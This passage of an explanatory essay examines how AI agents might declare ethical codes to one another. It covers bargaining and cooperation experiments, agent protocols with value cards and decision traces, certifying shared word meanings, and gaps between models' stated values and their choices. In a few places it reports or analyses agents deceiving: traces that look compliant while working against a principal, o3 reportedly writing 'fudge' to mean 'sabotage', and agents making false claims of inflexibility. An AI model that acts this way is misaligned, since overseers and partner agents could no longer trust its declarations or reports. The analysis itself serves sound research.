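| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

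Full disclosure helped GPT-6 Sol in one setting and hurt it in another, so a designer can't decide how much a model should disclose by testing it in only one setting. The losses arose because agents used the extra detail to demand better terms. In the auctions, buyers often offered less than sellers asked, so trades that would have benefited both sides fell through.

One exchange between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 shows that knowing more about each other's values can reduce agents' total gain. When each agent knew only its own values, they swapped one unit of each good and achieved half the possible gain. When they also knew each other's rankings, they swapped two units for two and achieved all of it. When they knew each other's exact values, one agent got two units for one, which was better for that agent but reduced the total gain to 75 per cent of the maximum. Erdogan and colleagues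 selected this example, but Claude Sonnet 5 usually did better with full disclosure.

Disclosing ethical codes could plausibly have similar effects, since ranking values resembles ranking goods, and giving values weights resembles giving goods exact valuations. These effects should be weaker between care robots that don't aim to maximise their own gain. Erdogan and colleagues recommend giving agents enough information to identify useful actions, and judging any further detail by how it affects the outcome. This favours disclosing the parts of an ethical code that are relevant to the task.

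Negotiation after disclosure may matter more than the disclosure itself. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes "revelation games", in which two players can truthfully reveal private information before two rounds of offers. The players' scores depended more on how they negotiated than on what they revealed.

The information disclosed may also be personal. If a companion robot's code includes the rule "never offer this resident alcohol", declaring it reveals something about the resident's health to every partner. Selecting what to share only partly reduces this exposure, since Exanna agents still gave away three-quarters of their private information. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that language-model agents become more likely to treat sensitive details as shareable after seeing other agents disclose theirs. Exchanging declarations could therefore encourage agents to reveal more than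 their principals intended. A form with fixed fields would probably be safer than an open conversation about values.

### Will a partner refuse to cooperate?

An agent may turn down a deal because of a declared difference that would never have caused trouble. The best available test of this uses similarity instead of declared codes. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) had nine language models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt gave each model a score, from 0 to 100 per cent, for how similar its partner was to it.

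Six models always defected at a score of 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of games at a score of 80 per cent, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o chose roughly at random at every score.

All the models except GPT-4o also defected almost every time when the prompt didn't mention similarity, so a low score couldn't make them much less cooperative, and these results don't necessarily show a refusal to deal with strangers. However, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but described it as unavailable, so learning that the score was 0 did turn their cooperation into defection.

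The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own gain. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability *b* and otherwise defects. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 3*b* and defecting 1, so cooperating is better when *b* is above 1/3. A model that reasons this way defects on a dissimilar partner because it expects the partner to defect, not because it disapproves of the partner's code. A believable promise from the partner to cooperate might therefore change that expectation.

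Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described the measure as one of difference instead of similarity, so a declaration that starts with what the agents share might get a better reception. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise, so a yes-or-no compatibility answer could also win an agent more trust than it deserves.

An earlier experiment suggests a different conclusion. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each player got 10 points a round and chose how many to put into a pot, which grew by 60 per cent before the players split it equally. The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or as the same model as the player. The second description was false, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3.

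The table gives the average change in a model's contribution when it was told it was playing against itself. Both players received the same instruction, either to prioritise the common good or to maximise their own payoff. In the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models of their opponent's identity each round, and stopped asking for their reasoning.

| Model | Study 1, common good | Study 1, own payoff | Study 2, common good | Study 2, own payoff |
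|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first study, the models with the more generous instructions gave less to a supposed copy of themselves, which a simple preference for their own kind would not explain. Most of the effect disappeared in the second study. In a third, where each model actually played against three copies of itself, Claude Sonnet 4 with the common-good instruction gave up to about 2.5 points more when it knew this. Only five or six of the nine combinations of instructions in the first two studies produced significant differences, and the experiment tested disclosure of a name rather than an ethical code. It suggests that disclosure can increase or reduce cooperation, and that a change of wording can matter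 as much as the information disclosed.

The human evidence for refusal is stronger. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies of attitudes that people regard as matters of fundamental right and wrong. In both China and the United States, people with stronger moral convictions about an issue want more social and physical distance from those who disagree. In experiments, they sat farther away from someone they believed disagreed with them. In bargaining games adapted to political issues, people with moral convictions made more aggressive demands and compromised less when they thought the other player disagreed with them.

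Groups may have trouble even agreeing on how to settle the disagreement. A research plan in the grant database Grantome predicts that people will find it much harder to agree on a procedure for deciding moral issues than other issues. It proposes testing this by asking students, in mixed or like-minded groups, to agree on a fair procedure. The same design would suit AI agents that have to agree on a tie-break rule.

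It is unclear how much of this applies to AI agents. A program that maximises a welfare function has no urge to distance itself from others, though language models learn from human writing and might imitate the reaction. The findings apply more directly to the agents' principals. A family or a nursing manager who reads a declaration may withdraw a robot because of one sentence in it, even if the robots would have worked together well.

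Presenting a rule as a local convention might reduce that risk. Skitka and colleagues distinguish moral convictions from conventions. People accept that a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, may differ elsewhere. Saying "On this ward, a nurse approves walks" will probably provoke less resistance than saying that safety is sacred, provided the robot really treats its rule as a convention.

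### Sorting into like-minded groups

If agents can choose their partners, repeated refusals may sort them into groups with similar codes. Some evidence suggests that language-model agents would do this. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) gave pairs of agents particular values and had them talk. Pairs with more similar values reported more trust and closeness afterwards. According to *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), earlier studies found that such agents prefer similar partners when they choose from a menu that labels each candidate's attributes. A public register of declared codes would be such a menu.

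Evidence from freer settings is harder to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that, in a social network of language-model agents, members of the same community posted more similar content than random pairs did. The agents may have sought each other out or grown alike by reading each other's posts. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that, compared with people, models chose peers whose beliefs were slightly further from their own, so human behavior may overstate the risk.

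Agents might also group themselves by maker instead of by ethical code. *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes a preference for partners with the same social characteristics from one for partners with the same beliefs. Codes differ between makers, so the two preferences could produce the same groups. An experimenter would have to vary the maker's name and the declared code separately to tell the preferences apart.

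Sorting agents by ethical code gives them fewer differences to reconcile, but it also leaves some without partners. In a hypothetical ward, five robots have one code, three have another, and every job needs two robots. They can form four pairs if they work with anyone, but only three if they insist on a partner with the same code, which leaves two robots idle. Insisting makes sense here only if the one mixed pair would do more harm than good.

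### Working out whether to disclose

A designer can estimate the gains and losses from disclosure in points and compare them. In a hypothetical example, an agent is about to start a joint task. Without disclosure, there is a 10 per cent chance that a difference between the codes will make the task fail halfway, losing 50 points. Disclosure would prevent this, so it saves 0.1 × 50 = 5 points on average. Preparing and exchanging the declaration uses up 1 point. Disclosure also creates a 20 per cent chance that the partner will refuse a harmless deal worth 10 points, an average loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Disclosure therefore gains 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 points on average.

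net benefit = 5 − 1 − 2 = 2

The agent should therefore disclose. The next table shows how far each estimate can move, with the others held fixed, before the answer changes.

| Estimate | Starting value | Silence is better when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a failure | 0.1 | below 0.06 |
| Loss from a failure | 50 | below 30 |
| Cost of the declaration | 1 | above 3 |
| Chance of refusing a harmless deal | 0.2 | above 0.4 |
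| Value of that deal | 10 | above 20 |

Smaller errors can add up. If the chance of failure is 0.08 and the chance of refusal is 0.3, the benefit is 4 − 1 − 3 = 0. The original estimate of 2 points also leaves out the loss of privacy and bargaining power, so silence is better if those losses total more than 2 points. And the estimate holds only if disclosure prevents every failure. If the agents also need a tie-break rule and don't have one, disclosure might prevent only half of the failures, in which case they would gain 2.5 points and lose 3.

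Disclosure is more worthwhile when agents repeat similar tasks. Suppose the chance of failure is only 0.05. For a single task, disclosure saves 2.5 points but loses 3, 1 of which comes from making the declaration. If one declaration serves ten similar tasks, that loss falls to 0.1 points per task, and disclosure gains 2.5 − 0.1 − 2 = 0.4 points each time.

The agent could also wait and explain itself only when a failure is about to happen. With the original numbers, it would then pay the cost of 1 in one task out of ten, and no partner would refuse in advance. If the late explanation saves a share *k* of the 50 points, waiting is worth

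0.1 × (50*k* − 1) = 5*k* − 0.1

This is more than 2 when *k* is above 0.42. Waiting is reasonable for a scheduling error that the agents can correct, but it is a poor choice at the garden door, because an explanation does little good once the resident has gone out alone.

Waiting has another drawback, which the formula omits because it counts every refusal as a loss. A refusal may be right by the refusing agent's code. Suppose the deal is worth 10 points to the disclosing agent but requires locking residents in at night, which the partner's code scores at −15. If both makers accept a common scale, the deal has a total value of −5, and a refusal prevents that loss. The refusals then add 0.2 × 5 = 1 point instead of subtracting 2, and the net benefit of disclosure rises from 2 to 5. An agent that stays silent to avoid such a refusal gets its partner's cooperation only by withholding the fact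 that would have led the partner to refuse.

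## Exchanging declarations and checking that the words mean the same

Suppose the walking robot's maker decides to disclose the nurse rule. The robot needs a channel with a place for such a rule, and words that the door robot applies to the same things. Widely used protocols already provide a channel, but they do much less to give the rule a place in it or to ensure that both robots mean the same thing by the words.

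### What agents already tell each other

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google announced in April 2025, lets one agent delegate a task to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. Both are now open-source projects of the Linux Foundation.

An A2A agent publishes an Agent Card at a standard web address. According to *The Cost of Saying Hello* (Varshney, 2026), the card in version 1.0.0 of the protocol covers the agent's identity, supported interfaces and skills. Under MCP's July 2026 revision, a server answers one query with its protocol versions, capabilities and instructions, and another with a list of its tools. Neither protocol appears to have a field for values. A maker could put the nurse rule in a skill's description or in MCP's instructions, but a partner's software would have no reason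 to treat it as part of an ethical code.

A partner may also ignore a field that does exist. Varshney ran each protocol's official software against a minimal partner that could only repeat a message. In one test, the partner advertised a protocol version that doesn't exist. The MCP clients refused within about 4 milliseconds and named the unsupported version. The A2A client read a card that claimed version 99.0.0 and completed its tasks without any warning.

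The client followed the A2A rules, under which the version on the card is only a description and the server checks compatibility on each request. Nothing went wrong, because the partner was running version 1.0, but an incompatibility would have appeared only with the first task message. Version numbers are far easier to compare than ethical codes, so a values field on the A2A card would achieve little unless the protocol also required a check before work starts.

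Sending a declaration this way would be quick. Over a simulated connection with a 50-millisecond round trip, the A2A client needed one exchange and 62 milliseconds to find out that a partner lacked a required skill. Older versions of MCP needed three exchanges and 231 milliseconds. An agent could presumably rule out a partner with an unacceptable code just as fast.

An A2A client can also save a card and skip the exchange next time, but it has no easy way to tell when the saved copy is out of date. If the walking robot's maker drops the nurse rule, the door robot may keep relying on it for weeks. MCP's new revision lets a server specify how long a saved answer stays valid, and a declared code would need a similar expiry date.

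### A card for values

Mnemom's *Agent Alignment Protocol (AAP)* adds the missing field. It is a company's open-source proposal, which attaches an Alignment Card to the A2A card and can also record an agent's use of MCP tools. Apart from a version number and an identifier, the card has four parts:

- The principal part gives the type of principal, such as a human, and the agent's relationship to it, such as delegated authority.
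- The values part lists the agent's declared values as short labels, along with practices that conflict with them.
- The "autonomy envelope" lists what the agent may do alone, what it must never do, and when it must escalate. Mnemom's example is a shopping agent that escalates any purchase above 100.
- The audit commitment covers the agent's records of its decisions: their format, how long the agent keeps them, and whether others can query them.

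The next table shows constructed cards for the two robots at the garden door.

| Part of the card | Door robot | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Declared values | harm_prevention, transparency, freedom | harm_prevention, transparency, accountability |
| Conflicts with | neglect | neglect |
| May do alone | open_door, close_door | escort_indoors |
| Must escalate | fire alarm | any trip off the ward |
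| Must never do | lock_resident_in | leave_ward_unapproved |

The entry "any trip off the ward" is useful because a door robot that reads it can keep the door shut until a nurse has approved the walk. The declared values are much less informative, because a walking robot without the nurse rule could list the same three labels. Mnemom's example card also gives its values no weights, so the robots with safety weights of 0.6 and 0.8 could publish identical lists. The card has no field for factual beliefs either, so Robin Hood could not have learned from Little John's card that Little John thought Peter was poor.

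The protocol's second component is a decision trace, which the agent writes as it works. Each entry records the options the agent considered, the one it chose and why, the values it applied, and whether it had to escalate. In Mnemom's example, a shopping agent scores one product at 0.85 and another at 0.72, and notes that it lowered the second score because the product was sponsored.

Verification software then compares the trace with the card. It checks whether the agent stayed within its permitted actions, avoided the forbidden ones, escalated when required and applied only values it had declared. It also scores the similarity between trace and card from 0 to 1, and issues a warning if the score is below 0.50.

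Some of these checks depend heavily on wording. The software matches actions by name, so a ban on "leave_ward" would not catch an action the robot logged as "garden_walk". The door robot could record "harm_prevention" as its reason for opening the door or for keeping it shut, and the label would match its card either way.

The third component is the value coherence check, which two agents run before they start work. It takes both cards and a description of the task, and returns a compatibility verdict, a score and a list of conflicts. If there is a conflict, Mnemom suggests that the agents escalate to their principals or negotiate the scope of the task. In *Show HN*, a post announcing the protocol, its developer writes that an agent that values "move fast" and one that values "rollback safety" would register low coherence.

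Mnemom's introduction to the protocol does not give the formula for the score. A constructed one shows how much a comparison of labels can achieve:

score = (labels on both cards) / (different labels on the two cards together)

The two cards above share two of four labels, so they score 2/4 = 0.5. If the walking robot's maker had written "resident_safety" instead of "harm_prevention", the cards would share one of five labels and score 0.2. If both makers had copied the same three labels from a template, the cards would score 1. The robots would do the same thing at the garden door in all three cases. Better software might recognise that "resident_safety" and "harm_prevention" are related, but it would still have only the labels to compare.

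The list of conflicting practices adds little, because it names things that hardly any agent would declare as values, such as "deceptive_marketing" and "hidden_fees" in the list for Mnemom's shopping agent. The difficult conflicts are between values that both makers are proud of, such as safety and freedom.

Mnemom acknowledges several limits of its protocol. The main one for agents with different codes is that the coherence check compares only declared values, without verifying that the agents hold them or will act on them. An agent can also produce perfect traces while working against its principal, and a verified trace shows only consistency with the card, which may itself describe bad values. Traces are samples, so they may miss important reasoning between entries. Mnemom tested the protocol on agents built on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, and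 it may miss some behavior in agents built on other types.

No one seems to have independently tested whether the coherence check prevents failures. Early interest was also slight. Ecosyste.ms' package index page, *@mnemom/agent-alignment-protocol*, listed 12 versions in the first month but no GitHub stars or forks, the usual signs that outside developers have noticed a project. For now, the protocol is best read as a specification of what a declaration might contain.

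*Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026) attaches values to delegated authority instead. When an agent delegates a task, it sets limits, such as limits on spending and time and a "values floor". The recipient can tighten these limits but never loosen them. For example, a nurse's scheduling agent could require an escort on every outing, and the walking robot could then not hand the job to a robot that ignored the requirement. This works down a chain of command, but the door robot and the walking robot are peers, so neither can set a floor for the other. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the internet's standards body, and it has no official standing.

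### The same label for different judgments

The two robots on the ward both declare "harm_prevention". In a constructed example, their makers ask each of them whether certain events are harmful.

| Event | Door robot | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| A resident slips on a wet step | Harmful | Harmful |
| Staff keep a resident indoors all week against her wishes | Harmful | Not harmful |
| A resident with diabetes asks for cake and gets it | Not harmful | Harmful |

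The door robot counts a loss of freedom as harm and a freely chosen risk as the resident's own business, while the walking robot counts only injury and illness as harm. Either usage is defensible, but a robot that sees its partner declare the same word will expect it to judge all three events the same way. Matching declarations may therefore leave the robots worse off than no declarations would, because they give the robots a reason to stop checking.

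*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets policy and tells another to "flag high-risk cases". If the second agent has a narrower idea of high risk, it misses real threats while both believe they are enforcing the same policy.

Even copies of one model can diverge in this way after fine-tuning, an update or a change of instructions. Schoenegger and colleagues also cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 consistently used the word "fudge" in its written reasoning to mean "sabotage". A partner that took "fudge" in its ordinary sense would badly underestimate what such an agent was planning.

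### Certifying one word at a time

As a remedy, Schoenegger and colleagues propose testing how agents use a word rather than how they define it. They take the idea from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who described the meaning of an expression by the situations in which a speaker would assent to it or dissent from it. Two agents pass if they give the same answers, even if their internal workings are completely different.

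The test uses a set of events that both agents can observe, such as images, transactions or descriptions of online posts. Each event has a public identifier. For a given word and event, each agent assents (the word applies), dissents (it does not) or answers neutrally. A public ledger that nobody can secretly alter stores every answer, so an outsider can repeat the calculation.

If one agent assents and the other dissents, they contradict each other. If one has an opinion and the other is neutral, Schoenegger and colleagues call the difference "contrary" and do not count it as a contradiction. The protocol counts three things for each word:

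- *n* is the number of events on which at least one agent has an opinion.
- *k* is the number on which both do.
- *c* is the number on which they contradict each other.

The observed disagreement is *p* = *c*/*k*. A small sample can make this look better than it is, so the protocol calculates an upper limit on the true rate, called the Wilson bound:

*u* = [*p* + *z*²/(2*k*) + *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k* + *z*²/(4*k*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*k*)

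Here *z* depends on the confidence level the principals choose, and is 1.645 for 95 per cent. The word passes if *u* is no higher than a threshold τ and the coverage, *k*/*n*, reaches a chosen minimum. The words that pass make up the certified core, and the agents use only those words in decisions that require them to agree. They can still use other words when the stakes are low.

With no contradictions, the bound simplifies to *z*²/(*k* + *z*²), which makes it easy to calculate how many comparisons a word needs. The table gives the minimum number at 95 per cent confidence. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest thresholds of about 0.02 to 0.05 where safety is critical and 0.10 to 0.20 for exploratory work.

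| Threshold τ | Comparisons needed with no contradiction | With one contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 133 | 222 |
| 0.05 | 52 | 87 |
| 0.10 | 25 | 42 |
| 0.20 | 11 | 20 |

The guarantee covers each word separately. If a decision uses five words and the agents disagree about each in up to 5 per cent of cases, they may disagree about at least one of them in up to 25 per cent. Certifying each word in a phrase also doesn't certify the phrase. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that agents can agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk", and a care home would have the same problem with "informed consent".

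Larger groups need more tests because certifying some pairs doesn't certify the others, and ten robots form 45 pairs. If the first robot contradicts the second in 5 per cent of cases, and the second contradicts the third in another 5 per cent, the first and third may contradict each other in 10 per cent, even if all three always have an opinion. Schoenegger and colleagues designed the protocol for two agents and leave this question open.

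Certificates also go out of date, since an update can change how an agent uses a word. The protocol repeats the test at intervals on fresh events and removes any word that fails. To restore a removed word, the agents can renegotiate. The agent that has given more assents and dissents for that word counts as more "entrenched", so the other agent adopts its usage, and both take the test again.

### What the experiments found

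Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents with six colour words. Each run used 400 events for certification and another 600 to measure disagreement afterwards, with a threshold of 0.05. To imitate the inconsistency of real models, they made 5 per cent of answers neutral and reversed 1 per cent of the rest.

| Condition | Disagreement using all words | Using certified words only | Average words certified |
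|---|---|---|---|
| Identical usage, with noise | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 of 6 |
| One agent differs on some words | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 of 6 |
| Random usage | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 of 6 |

Certification cut disagreement by 72 per cent in the second condition and by 96 per cent in the third. Most of the remaining disagreement came from the built-in noise. If two identical agents each reverse 1 per cent of their answers, they contradict each other in about 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 2 per cent, of cases.

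Certification leaves the agents with a smaller vocabulary. Agents with random usage had no certified words in 95 of 100 runs. This is the right result, but it leaves them with no words to use. The 1.8 per cent must come from the few runs in which a word passed. Even the agents with identical usage lost about two of their six words to noise.

In a second simulation, one agent's usage changed after 10 of 50 periods. Without new tests, disagreement on certified words rose from 2.2 to 4.6 per cent. That is below the 5 per cent threshold, but it is an average over the whole core of 4.4 words. If a single word caused the rise, disagreement about that word went up by more than 10 percentage points. Repeated testing found the word and removed it, which brought disagreement back to about 2 per cent and reduced the core to 3.5 words. Renegotiation raised the core to 4.0 words.

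The test with language models is closer to the problem of ethical codes. Schoenegger and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, as content moderators, each on 150 examples, with different patterns of labels. The moderators applied six words to invented posts: "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". With a threshold of 0.06, only "benign" (no contradictions) and "sensitive" (2 per cent) passed. When the moderators used only these two words, disagreement fell from 5.3 to 2.6 per cent.

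This result is less reliable than the simulations. The final measurement used 50 posts, so two words gave at most 100 comparisons, and the 2.6 per cent probably reflects only one or two contradictions. The models were also deliberately trained to differ, so the experiment can't show how often models from different makers disagree about "harmful".

But the words that failed are the ones a care home would most want. Without "harmful", the moderators could not safely exchange moral warnings, and without "escalate", they could not count on each other to call a person in the same cases. Yet they did not use these words very differently. If all six words contributed equally to the 5.3 per cent, the four that failed had an average disagreement of about 7 per cent. With 120 certification events and 95 per cent confidence, three contradictions would be enough for a word to fail.

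### Extending the method to moral words

Colour words suit this kind of test because disputed shades are common and little depends on them. Moral words are harder to test this way because agents agree on how to apply them in nearly every case they encounter, and the few cases where they disagree may be the ones that cause harm.

Suppose "harmful" is hard to apply in 2 per cent of events on the ward, and the robots contradict each other in all of them. A random sample of 200 events will contain about four such cases. With four contradictions, the Wilson bound is 0.044, so the word passes at a threshold of 0.05. The certificate is accurate, since the robots do agree 98 per cent of the time, but the nurses can't use it to tell whether the robots agree about a hard case like the garden door.

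Testing the hard cases separately would expose the disagreement. The robots would need at least 52 such cases to certify the word for them at the same threshold. Finding 52 by random sampling would require about 2,600 events, so the designers would probably write the cases themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did for value trade-offs. The result would then depend on who wrote them. If one maker chose only cases about falls and medicines, another maker more concerned with freedom would have good reason to reject the certificate.

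Neutral answers can also hide a moral disagreement. In the colour simulations, a word needed a coverage of only 0.10. Suppose at least one robot has an opinion on 600 events, both have one on only 60 of these, all easy cases, and they agree on all 60. The bound is 0.043 and the coverage is 0.10, so the word passes. In the other 540 events, one robot had a view about harm and the other had none. A robot with no view may carry on with its task, which is serious if its partner thinks someone is in danger. For moral words, designers should set a much higher minimum coverage, or count a neutral answer as a contradiction when the partner sees harm.

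Failing the test is also harder to interpret. Two agents that disagree about "red" probably draw the line between colours in different places. Two robots that disagree about whether a solitary walk is harmful may define harm differently, but they may also have different estimates of the risk of a fall, or agree on both and weigh the risk differently against the pleasure of the walk. Designers could separate these explanations by repeating the test in stages:

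- Both robots first receive the same facts, such as a 20 per cent chance of a fall. Any disagreement that disappears was about beliefs.
- They then receive the same definition as well, such as "harmful means likely to cause an injury that needs treatment". Any disagreement that disappears now was about the word.
- If they still disagree, the cause is probably a difference in their values, or a vague word in the definition, such as "likely".

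Agents can't remove a difference in values by improving their vocabulary, and it would be a mistake to try by renegotiating what words mean. The rule that the more entrenched agent prevails is a reasonable tie-break for colours, but for "harmful" it would favour whichever robot had been readier to give an opinion. If the walking robot stays neutral when it is unsure and the door robot never does, the walking robot has to adopt the door robot's usage. If the walking robot also chooses its actions by whether they are harmful, changing the word's meaning changes its ethical code as well as its messages.

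It would be safer for the walking robot to learn what the door robot means by "harmful" while keeping its own meaning. It could then report that an event is "harmful in the door robot's sense", much as Robin Hood can judge Little John by Little John's beliefs without sharing them. The robots would understand each other, but their makers would still have to decide whose sense of harm should apply to the door.

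Two agents can also use a word the same way and both be wrong. The two moderators never contradicted each other about "benign" during certification, but they could both have called a dangerous post benign. On the ward, two robots that both ignored loneliness would easily pass a test of whether they agree on "harmful". The human principals should therefore answer the test cases too, at least for words that affect residents' safety or freedom.

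Designers could combine certification with the Alignment Card by linking each value label to the public test cases and the agent's answers. The extra text would be short, because the cases already have identifiers. Varshney measured 24 tokens (the units in which language models read text) for a skill on an A2A card. If each entry took the same number, 60 cases would add 1,440 tokens, less than 1 per cent of a 200,000-token context window (the amount of text that a model can take in at once). A partner could compare those answers with its own before the first task, but it would still have to trust that the agent would act as it had answered, which Schoenegger and colleagues assume.

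When agents cannot confirm that they mean the same thing by a moral word, they can often use plainer words instead. "Outside", "alone" and "approved by a nurse" are much easier to certify than "harmful", and each robot can apply its own code to the facts they describe. The robots at the garden door did not need a common idea of harm, because the walking robot only had to report that it was leaving to find a nurse and that the resident would be alone until it came back.

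## Checking whether a declaration is true

Suppose the two robots on the ward have exchanged declarations and confirmed that they use the words "outside", "alone" and "approved by a nurse" in the same way. The door robot now knows what the walking robot's declaration means, but not whether it is true. An agent may misdescribe itself by mistake, because neither it nor its maker knows how it will behave, or deliberately, because it gains by misleading its partner. Better testing can correct a mistake, but an agent that gains from a false declaration also needs a reason not to make one.

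### When stated values and choices differ

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models, which may endorse a principle in general and then decide differently in a concrete case. Psychologists call this mismatch the value-action gap.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, measured the gap between the values models state and the actions they choose. They tested seven models on 56 values in 132 settings, each of which combined one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as work in India. The models first stated how far they agreed with each value. In a separate task, they chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. Each model gave 7,392 pairs of answers. The table shows the mismatches for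 four of the models.

| Model | Agreed with the value, acted against it | Disagreed with the value, acted on it | Share of pairs that did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

Shen and colleagues' main measure, the F1 score, makes the gap look wider. It runs from 0 to 1 and here leaves out every case in which a model agreed with a value and then acted on it. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.18, although 81 per cent of its answers matched, and the best model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.56. But the raw match rates make the models look more consistent than they are, because the models agreed with most values in both tasks. A model that agreed at random three times in four in each task would match itself in 62.5 per cent of cases (0.75² + 0.25²).

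Claude Sonnet 4's errors were mostly in claiming values that it didn't act on, so a partner that relied on its declaration would sometimes be let down. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly made the opposite error, acting on values that it hadn't claimed. Some of the mismatches may be disagreements about what a word means. In one case, a model rejected the value "social power" in a work setting in India, then chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, as many managers do without wanting power.

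In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared ten models with 47 people. Each answered a standard questionnaire about ten broad values, then chose among actions in situations taken from Reddit posts asking for advice. The correlation between their stated values and the values they acted on was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. The models' choices correlated with one another at 0.99 or higher, so a partner could have predicted a model's overall pattern of choices better from the choices of another company's model than from the model's own questionnaire answers.

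The models may still clash. The figures average thousands of choices over ten values, which can hide disagreements in hard cases like those Zhang and colleagues collected. The tasks also differ. The questionnaire is about the respondent and the situations are about somebody else, so a person who cares little about security may still advise a stranger to keep a steady job.

Makers often put an ethical code into an agent's instructions, and Huang and colleagues tested something similar. When they asked four models to pick the action that expressed a given value, the models were right in 88.7 per cent of cases. Two human experts averaged 91.3 per cent on a sample, so much of the shortfall may come from ambiguous questions. When the models had to act as a person who held the value, their accuracy fell, by up to 6.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent can therefore recognise a value in its declaration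 but apply it less consistently.

The gap between a model's stated values and its choices depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that stated values predicted forced choices much better when models could answer neutrally about the values, which filtered out weak preferences. When models could also answer "depends" in the concrete scenarios, many did so consistently, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) tested whether models kept to a decision once the prompt named the values behind each option. Consistency generally rose with alignment training and model size, but evaluators should be wary of any change in a model's decision, because the options on a real hospital ward aren't labeled with values.

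Asking an agent to reason more does not reliably make it act on its declared values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that the gap between stated values and behavior persisted across 4,941 scenarios even when models reasoned explicitly about values. Auditing and rewriting the final output helped more than intervening in the reasoning.

A maker should therefore base the declaration on the agent's choices in realistic tests, not on the agent's description of itself, and should state the error rate. An imperfect declaration can still be useful. If the walking robot declares that it always escorts residents, but tests at doors like this one show that it does so 85 per cent of the time, the door robot should still open the door, because the chance of an escort is well above the 5/9 it needs.

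### Why an agent might lie

*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) defines cheap talk as unmediated, non-binding conversation that has no direct effect on payoffs. An unchecked declaration of an ethical code fits this definition. Whether to believe it depends on what the speaker wants. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can credibly reveal everything to a listener with the same interests, but talk between parties with directly opposed interests conveys no information.

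Two agents with different ethical codes usually have partly aligned interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed this situation and found that the speaker in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

In a constructed example, the door robot wants to match the level of caution that the walking robot's code requires, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The walking robot's maker is worried about liability and wants the level to be 0.1 higher than the code requires. An exact report is not credible, because a robot whose code requires 0.5 would report 0.6, and the door robot would learn to discount it.

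A report of "low" or "high" can be credible, though. Suppose "low" means below 0.3 and "high" means above it, and the door robot responds with the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A walking robot whose true level is 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so either word suits it equally well. Every robot below 0.3 does better with "low" and every robot above 0.3 does better with "high", so they all tell the truth. With a bias of 0.1, no division into three or more ranges keeps reports truthful, and once the bias reaches 0.25, even two ranges don't. Agents whose interests differ may therefore be believable when they declare a ranking such as "safety before freedom", but not when they declare exact weights.

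### A game of claims

An agent has more reason to lie when its claim can determine who gives way. In this hypothetical extension of the concert game, both robots are flexible, meaning that each would accept either B or S. Before choosing, each robot either admits this or falsely claims to be inflexible, then acts in line with what it said. If both admit they are flexible, they toss the shared coin. If only one claims to be inflexible, the other gives way. If both claim to be inflexible, neither gives way and the residents sit alone.

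| | Player 2 admits flexibility | Player 2 claims to be inflexible |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 admits flexibility | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 claims to be inflexible | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

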